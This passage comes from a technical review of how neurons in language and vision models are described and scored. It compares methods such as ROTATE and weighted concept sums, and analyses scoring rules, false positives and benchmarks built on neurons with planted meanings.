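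ROTATE won against both in nearly every setting. Its margins over Transluce were largest on texts from the Pile, a large text collection, that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. It won 63% to 69% of those comparisons. Choi and colleagues had warned that their descriptions might not fit these weaker activations. Avrahamy and colleagues argue that weights aren't biased toward any activation range, so ROTATE includes meanings that appear at moderate activations.

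The setup of the test could also explain this. The judge sees only texts that activate the neuron, so a description isn't penalised for also fitting texts that don't. The prompt also instructs the judge to let a description win if one of its themes fits the text, and not to count the other themes against it. This favours long lists of themes. If each theme has a 10% chance of fitting a random text, a list of ten unrelated themes will fit about 65% of texts.

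Some of ROTATE's descriptions are lists of this kind. The one for neuron 496 in layer 12 mentions the word "the" and ten themes, including workplace interactions, strength, philosophical concepts, logins, geography and possibly female names. It won on a text about a cruise to the Panama Canal in which the neuron activated on "in the". Transluce's description, "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation", was clearly worse. But the winning description would do little to help someone who wanted to know when the neuron is inactive.

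The opposite happened with a neuron in layer 18 that activated on a sentence about prose poems. Transluce's description mentioned poetic forms and styles, while ROTATE's mentioned computer code, technical documents, syllables, fragments of Slavic languages, spoilers and coupons, but not poetry.

Longer lists should help most where the texts are most varied, so they could also explain why ROTATE's lead over Transluce grew at moderate activations. The comparison with the exemplar-based baseline is fairer because both methods had a limit of 50 words. ROTATE and this baseline were nearly tied on the 100 most activating texts from the Pile. ROTATE was ahead at ranks 100 to 500 and on texts from FineWeb, so length doesn't fully explain its advantage on less extreme or less familiar text. ROTATE's descriptions could still have covered more themes within the same limit.

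### Weights with and without activations

Several papers from later in 2026 are relevant to whether weights alone can show what a neuron does. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that a weight matrix can be divided in many ways, and that the parts the model uses can't be identified from the weights. The argument also applies to single vectors. A neuron's gate vector may match tokens that rarely occur together with the other conditions the neuron needs to activate. Such a channel would be in the weights without affecting the neuron's behaviour, which might explain some of the channels that failed the faithfulness test.

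Cao and colleagues therefore learn the parts of a matrix together with features of the model's activations, so that each part is tied to something the model represents. They tested the results with a judge who had to find one unrelated text among five. For an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the rate for guessing, with another method that learns its parts mainly from the weights. The result doesn't measure how much ROTATE would gain from using activations, because the other method wasn't ROTATE and the parts belonged to a whole matrix rather than to single neurons.

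Dividing a neuron by its weights is much easier in a model trained to have few nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a neuron that responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights. Each weight gets its own description, and the descriptions fall into groups that correspond to the neuron's facets: numbers with one, two or three digits, and numbers in general. In ordinary models, almost no individual weight can be described like this, so a method such as ROTATE has to look for directions that combine many weights.

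Shabalin and Piotrowski's formula for the two sides of a neuron, the gate vector plus or minus the input vector, could separate the signs more cleanly. Suppose neuron 9005's gate vector has a value of 1 for both "negative" and "until", while its input vector has 1 for "negative" and −1 for "until". The sum is then 2 for "negative" and 0 for "until", and the difference is 0 for "negative" and 2 for "until". Searching for channels in the sum and difference, instead of the two original vectors, would keep "until" out of the positive description.

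Each side of a neuron could still have several meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features that copied one side of a neuron typically activated about a third as often as the neuron.

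## How to score several descriptions of one neuron

The simulation score was designed for one description of one neuron. If a neuron has several meanings, each described separately, even a perfect description of one meaning gets a mediocre score because it predicts no activation where the neuron activates for the others. Averaging these scores can give a correct set of descriptions a lower score than a single vague description.

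### The ceiling for one meaning

Suppose a neuron has K meanings that never occur in the same text. It activates equally strongly for each of them, and it is active on a fraction p of the test inputs. Each meaning then accounts for a fraction q = p/K. A perfect description of one meaning predicts activity on exactly that fraction, and the neuron is active on all of it. For two quantities that are either on or off, the correlation is

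r = (fraction where both are on − p × q) / √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

Here both are on for a fraction q, so the top line is q(1 − p). Substituting p/K for q gives

r = √( (1 − p) / (K − p) )

Suppose the dice and poetry neuron is tested on 25 texts: 8 about dice, 8 about poetry and 9 on which the neuron is silent. Then p is 16/25, or 0.64. "Dice" and "poetry" each score √(0.36/1.36), or 0.51, and "dice or poetry" scores 1.

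The ceiling is higher when the neuron is active on a smaller share of the texts, but it only rises to 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two meanings, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. The same correct description can score 0.51 on one test set and 0.71 on another just because the neuron is inactive on a larger share of the texts in the second.

Descriptions of a neuron's rarer meanings get lower scores. If a neuron is rarely active, and 90% of its activity is about dice and 10% about poetry, a perfect description of the dice scores about 0.95 and a perfect description of the poetry about 0.32. Discarding low-scoring descriptions would therefore throw out a correct description of the poetry.

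If a neuron is simply on or off and its K descriptions don't overlap, their average score can't exceed 1/√K, however unevenly they divide the neuron's meanings. *NeuronScope* reports averages of 0.39 to 0.52 for Llama neurons with about five descriptions each, which is close to or above the limit of 0.45 for five descriptions. The limit is only a guide here, because real activations vary in strength and the number of descriptions also varies, but it suggests that many of these descriptions overlap.

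### The same descriptions under five rules

To compare scoring rules, suppose three of the nine silent texts are about other pastimes (chess, fishing and knitting) and one is about tax law. The table shows the scores for four pairs of descriptions, assuming a simulator that applies each description exactly as written.

| Descriptions | Own group | All texts, average | All texts, best | Union | Matching |
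|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dice", "poetry" | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| "dice", "rolling dice" | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| "pastimes", "hobbies" | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "dice", "tax law" | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The own-group rule tests each description on the exemplars it came from, plus the silent texts, and averages the results. Choi and colleagues' database scores descriptions this way, with a neuron's two signs as the groups. Under this rule, descriptions score well if they fit their groups, even if the pipeline grouped the exemplars badly. In the second row, the pipeline gets full marks even though it split the dice texts into two groups and missed poetry.

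Testing every description on all the texts doesn't solve the problem. Under both the average and the best score, the correct pair gets 0.51 and the vague pair gets 0.75, so a pipeline that optimised either score would learn to write "pastimes". The wrong description in the last row doesn't lower the best score. The best score also tends to rise with extra attempts, which accounts for much of the advantage that Kopf and colleagues report for the best of PRISM's five descriptions. Wrong descriptions do lower the average, but it doesn't distinguish a duplicate from a description of a second meaning.

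The union rule predicts that the neuron is active wherever any description in the set applies, then compares that prediction with the neuron's actual activity. Mu and Andreas did something similar for image networks in 2020 when they scored formulas containing OR. The union rule is the only one in the table that gives the correct pair a perfect score and every other pair a lower one. Adding "tax law" to the correct pair lowers the union score from 1 to 0.91, but only because one of the silent texts is about tax law.

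Matching assigns each activating text to the description that fits it best and counts how many texts have a fitting description. Avrahamy and colleagues' completeness test of ROTATE works this way. It penalizes "dice" and "rolling dice" for leaving out poetry, but it doesn't penalize "pastimes" and wouldn't penalize a hundred extra themes, because it uses only texts that activate the neuron. The head-to-head test in the same paper also favours long lists, even though its prompt tells the judge not to prefer a description for its length.

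Even the union rule doesn't lower the score for duplicates. "Dice", "rolling dice" and "poetry" together score 1, the same as "dice" and "poetry" alone. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compares a neuron's candidate labels with CLIP and drops lower-ranked ones if the similarity exceeds 0.81. This removes near-copies, but a label can differ in wording without adding a meaning. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the extra label just described the interiors it detects as mostly black and white. Redundant descriptions can also be found by removing them one at a time and recomputing the union score. The score stays at 1 without "rolling dice" but falls to 0.51 without "poetry".

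Bağcı and colleagues avoid the ceiling differently, by testing each description against its own *DUNE* subunit. A description of the dice subunit can be tested on all the texts, including those about poetry, where that subunit should be inactive. This works only if the neuron is divided correctly, because a *DUNE* user who split one meaning into two subunits could still write two accurate but nearly identical descriptions.

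### Weighted sums of concepts

The union rule assumes that a neuron responds equally strongly to each of its meanings. Suppose that it activates at 10 for dice and at 3 for poetry. On the same 25 texts, "dice or poetry" now scores 0.74, while "dice" alone scores 0.96. A pipeline that chose the higher-scoring description would drop poetry, even though the neuron responds to it. Weighting each description fixes this, since 10 × dice + 3 × poetry scores 1.

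Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used weighted sums of this kind for image networks, partly because the strongest exemplars account for little of what a neuron does. They switched off each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how the network's predictions changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

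Their method first estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then fits weights that predict the neuron's activation from the concepts. A search adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept doesn't improve the prediction enough. The number of concepts can therefore differ between neurons, and the search is unlikely to keep a duplicate, which would add almost nothing to the prediction.

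A larger SigLIP model was then the simulator. For the ImageNet networks, it predicted activations on 10,000 images that had not been used to choose the concepts or weights, and the weighted sum got a single score. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which gives each neuron one description. In a large vision transformer, the averages were 0.22 and 0.05.

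Neuron 136 activates most strongly on snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and methods that use only the top images describe it as a snow neuron. It also responds to dogs and similar animals at lower activations, and the weighted sum includes both the snow and the animal concepts.

The test is much fairer to a set of descriptions than any average of their separate scores. But the comparison with earlier methods isn't a fair test of whether several descriptions are better than one, because the weighted sum could use ten concepts and the earlier methods used one. Oikarinen and Weng's explainer and simulator were also related models, which may interpret a concept similarly, although the weighted sum still did better with a simulator from another model family.

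Correlation also somewhat overstates how good these descriptions are. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the network recovered only 7% of the loss caused by replacing them with a constant average. With the earlier methods, it recovered at most about 2%.

For gated neurons, a weight could also be negative. The two-coasts neuron would become 10 × East coast − 10 × West coast, and one score would cover both signs. A pair of descriptions split by sign and a set of descriptions for a single sign would then have the same form, so researchers could compare them on the same test.

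### False positives

Any scoring rule that counts inputs that don't activate the neuron needs enough of them, including some that would expose errors in the description. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the usual mixture of top-activating and random excerpts easily misses such errors. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' scoring sets had five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, at least one of the five random excerpts will mention it about 0.5% of the time. In nearly every other case, this half-wrong description can get a perfect score.

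Huang and colleagues therefore checked 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons directly for errors. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of these. One neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered half of those tokens.

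A perfect description of one meaning out of two would also cover half, but it would have no false positives. These descriptions had many, so missing meanings can't be the whole explanation. Some of the errors are also hard to identify. Over 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether a neuron that ignores pasta counts against a description such as "pizza and related food items". A set of five such descriptions would be even harder to refute.

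In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they would run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's value with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks on numbers, verb tense and capitals. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, except on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did far better. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour.

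That last result doesn't hold for every model, because one Llama neuron can switch the answer from a state's capital to the state. But it is a reason to be cautious about any score based only on activations. For a neuron with several meanings, the swap also has to match the description, because a neuron that carries the year in one context may do something unrelated in another.

### Which measures notice a missing meaning

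Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for the same two kinds of error. They started with a neuron's correct labels, which mark the inputs where its concept is present. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, as if it were too broad. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on idealised neurons and on real ones from vision and language models.

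Five measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others include several that researchers use for neuron descriptions. The figures for real neurons are:

| Measure | Score drops when half the labels are missing | Score drops when half the labels are false |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
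| Recall (share of active inputs covered) | 99% | 0% |
| AUROC, labels predicting activity | 95% | 59% |
| AUROC, activation predicting labels | 53% | 100% |

Most failures occur when the neuron is rarely active. If it is active on one input in a thousand, doubling the number of positive labels adds one error per thousand inputs, which barely changes some measures. Correlation does fall noticeably on random inputs, but a mixture of 25 top and 25 random inputs seldom includes the error. This is the "2001" problem described by Huang and colleagues. It also applies to Choi and colleagues' scores, since they used 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones.

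The last row shows the kind of AUROC that PRISM uses, which doesn't detect that "dice" leaves out poetry. Oikarinen and colleagues add that any test based on texts written to fit a description has this weakness, because those texts can't include what the description leaves out.

They treat a polysemantic neuron as an OR of several concepts, so a description of only one concept counts as too specific. That is right if the description is meant to cover the whole neuron, but wrong if it is one of a set. The measures that passed are therefore suitable for a set only if researchers apply them to the set's combined prediction.

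Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and random guessing is near 0, correlation scored 0.88 when computed on random inputs and 0.66 when computed on top and random inputs.

### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, prefer to measure different kinds of failure separately. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used three of their measures, clarity, responsiveness and purity, for CircuitLens. Clarity uses texts written to fit the description, while responsiveness and purity use natural texts that a language model has sorted by whether they fit. Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUROC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Purity is the average precision, which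 is high if nearly all the strongest activations are on texts that fit.

The three measures give quite different results on the dice and poetry neuron. The figures below use the same 25 texts for responsiveness and purity, with texts of equal activation in random order. They also assume that a tenth of the texts written for "pastimes" would involve dice or poetry.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
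|---|---|---|---|
| "dice" | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| "pastimes" | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| "dice or poetry" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

High clarity with low purity suggests that a description is correct but misses a meaning, while low clarity with high purity suggests that it is too broad. Puri and colleagues found examples of both. One feature was clearly polysemantic, and its description captured only the main concept. Another responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A pipeline could look for another description when clarity is high but purity is low, and stop when purity no longer improves.

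Puri and colleagues allow a neuron to have several unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them, which amounts to the union rule.

Puri and colleagues also applied their measures to Choi and colleagues' descriptions of 1,000 random neurons in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was worse. Choosing neurons by simulation score evidently doesn't favor those that one description covers. Puri and colleagues suggest that Choi and colleagues' explainer learned to do well on simulation in ways that made the other measures worse.

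Their fourth measure, faithfulness, multiplies a neuron's activation by various factors and checks whether the model writes more about the described concept. Neurons' average scores in four layers of Gemma 2 2B ranged from 0.009 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some factors are negative, so the measure can detect a concept that the neuron promotes through negative activations. But it counts only increases, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that it misses neurons that suppress a concept.

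### Scores without a description

A description can also score well because of how the test is designed. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that do well on existing tests without using the description. In Bills and colleagues' released data, each neuron's five strongest excerpts come first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions based on the descriptions.

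GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so the result means that a simulator can get a fairly good score by recognising which excerpts activate the neuron strongly, without identifying the tokens that activate it. A set of descriptions with many themes could score well in the same way, by making the simulator predict activity wherever a text resembles any of the exemplars.

In another common test, a language model reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. On stored results for 500 SAE features, a rule that only counted the marked tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

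Chen proposes two controls: the best score that any rule can get without the description, and the score with descriptions shuffled between features. One commercial model tested picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. On new passages that started at random points in the text, it scored 0.331 with the right descriptions of 49 SAE features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule based only on position scored 0.015. So descriptions can carry real information once the shortcuts are gone. Feature rankings on the old and new passages were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), so Chen didn't find that the shortcuts change which features rank highest.

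When a neuron has several descriptions, the shuffled control has to use the same number of descriptions from another neuron. Five descriptions of the wrong neuron have more chances to fit than one, as PRISM's control showed.

### Neurons with planted meanings

None of these scores shows how many meanings a real neuron has. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial neurons whose meanings they choose. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes 140 such neurons with one topic and 60 with two, such as winter sports and plants. Each is a language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to return 1 if a word is related to any of the neuron's topics and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is the probability that the model returns 1.

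They then had other language models describe the neurons. GPT-4 succeeded on 56% of tests when it chose its own words to try, and on 89% when it received ten words to start with, two related to the neuron and eight unrelated. It did no better when it could also try more words. GPT-4 often began with ordinary words such as "apple" and "car", which reveal little about a neuron for a narrow topic. The prompt mentioned that a neuron might respond to more than one concept, a hint that isn't always included in pipelines for real neurons.

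These rates cover both kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often GPT-4 found both topics. The scoring also might not have revealed when a description missed a topic. A judge reads the description and three words, and picks the word that should activate the neuron. Suppose the description is only "winter sports", but the correct word is about plants in half the tests. The judge will be right on the sports half and guess on the rest, for a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.67, which is twice the chance rate.

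More recent work on planted meanings has moved away from single neurons. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes whole language models to follow a known decision tree over ten named fields. AI agents see ten inputs with the model's decisions, then predict its decisions on new inputs. They do this both with and without the output of an interpretability tool. The results without the tool show how much of the success comes from the examples alone. Tests of neuron descriptions could use the same control by giving a simulator a few exemplars and no description.

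Gupta and Kumar compare a neuron's groups of images with the known classes of those images. This checks the grouping but not the wording of the descriptions. The classes also come from the dataset, so a neuron that responds only to vertical rails would seem to mix several classes.

Adding together the activations of two units with known meanings should imitate a real polysemantic neuron more closely. Researchers could give a pipeline only the sum and check directly whether it finds both meanings. They could also make one meaning ten times rarer or give its activations a negative sign.

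### A fair comparison

To test whether several descriptions are better than one, researchers would need to hold everything else equal, including the explainer, the exemplars and the total number of candidates. If they choose the single description from 25 candidates, they should choose the pair from 25 candidate pairs, rather than choosing each member of the pair from its own 25 candidates. In both cases, they should choose descriptions using one set of texts and report scores on another.

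The total length should also be equal, say 50 words for a single description or 25 for each of two. The single description must be allowed to use "or", because otherwise the test would measure the effect of banning lists. If "dice or poetry" scores as well as two separate descriptions, splitting has not made the neuron more predictable, though separate entries may still be easier to search.

The choice of inputs matters as much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a good method for choosing them, although it tests single descriptions of SAE features. Each feature gets up to 50 activating examples from across its range of activations, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones on which a similar feature is active. Two language models each write one-sentence descriptions of at most 120 tokens and test the other's. For a gated neuron, the activating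 examples would have to cover both signs. For the dice and poetry neuron, the harder examples would include chess and fishing, so that the description "pastimes" scores lower.

With 50 active examples out of 150, a description of one of two equal meanings can score at most 0.63, so separate scores would still be misleading. The simulator should instead receive the whole set of descriptions and make one signed prediction per token, with any weights fitted on the texts used to choose the descriptions. Scoring shuffled sets of the same size would show how much of the score comes from having more descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, mentions a related check of whether a description also fits unrelated features, which a long list of themes would probably fail.

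The sample should include neurons with only one meaning. For these neurons, a pipeline that always writes two descriptions must either repeat the same meaning or add a false one. A false meaning should lower the pipeline's score on inputs that don't activate the neuron.
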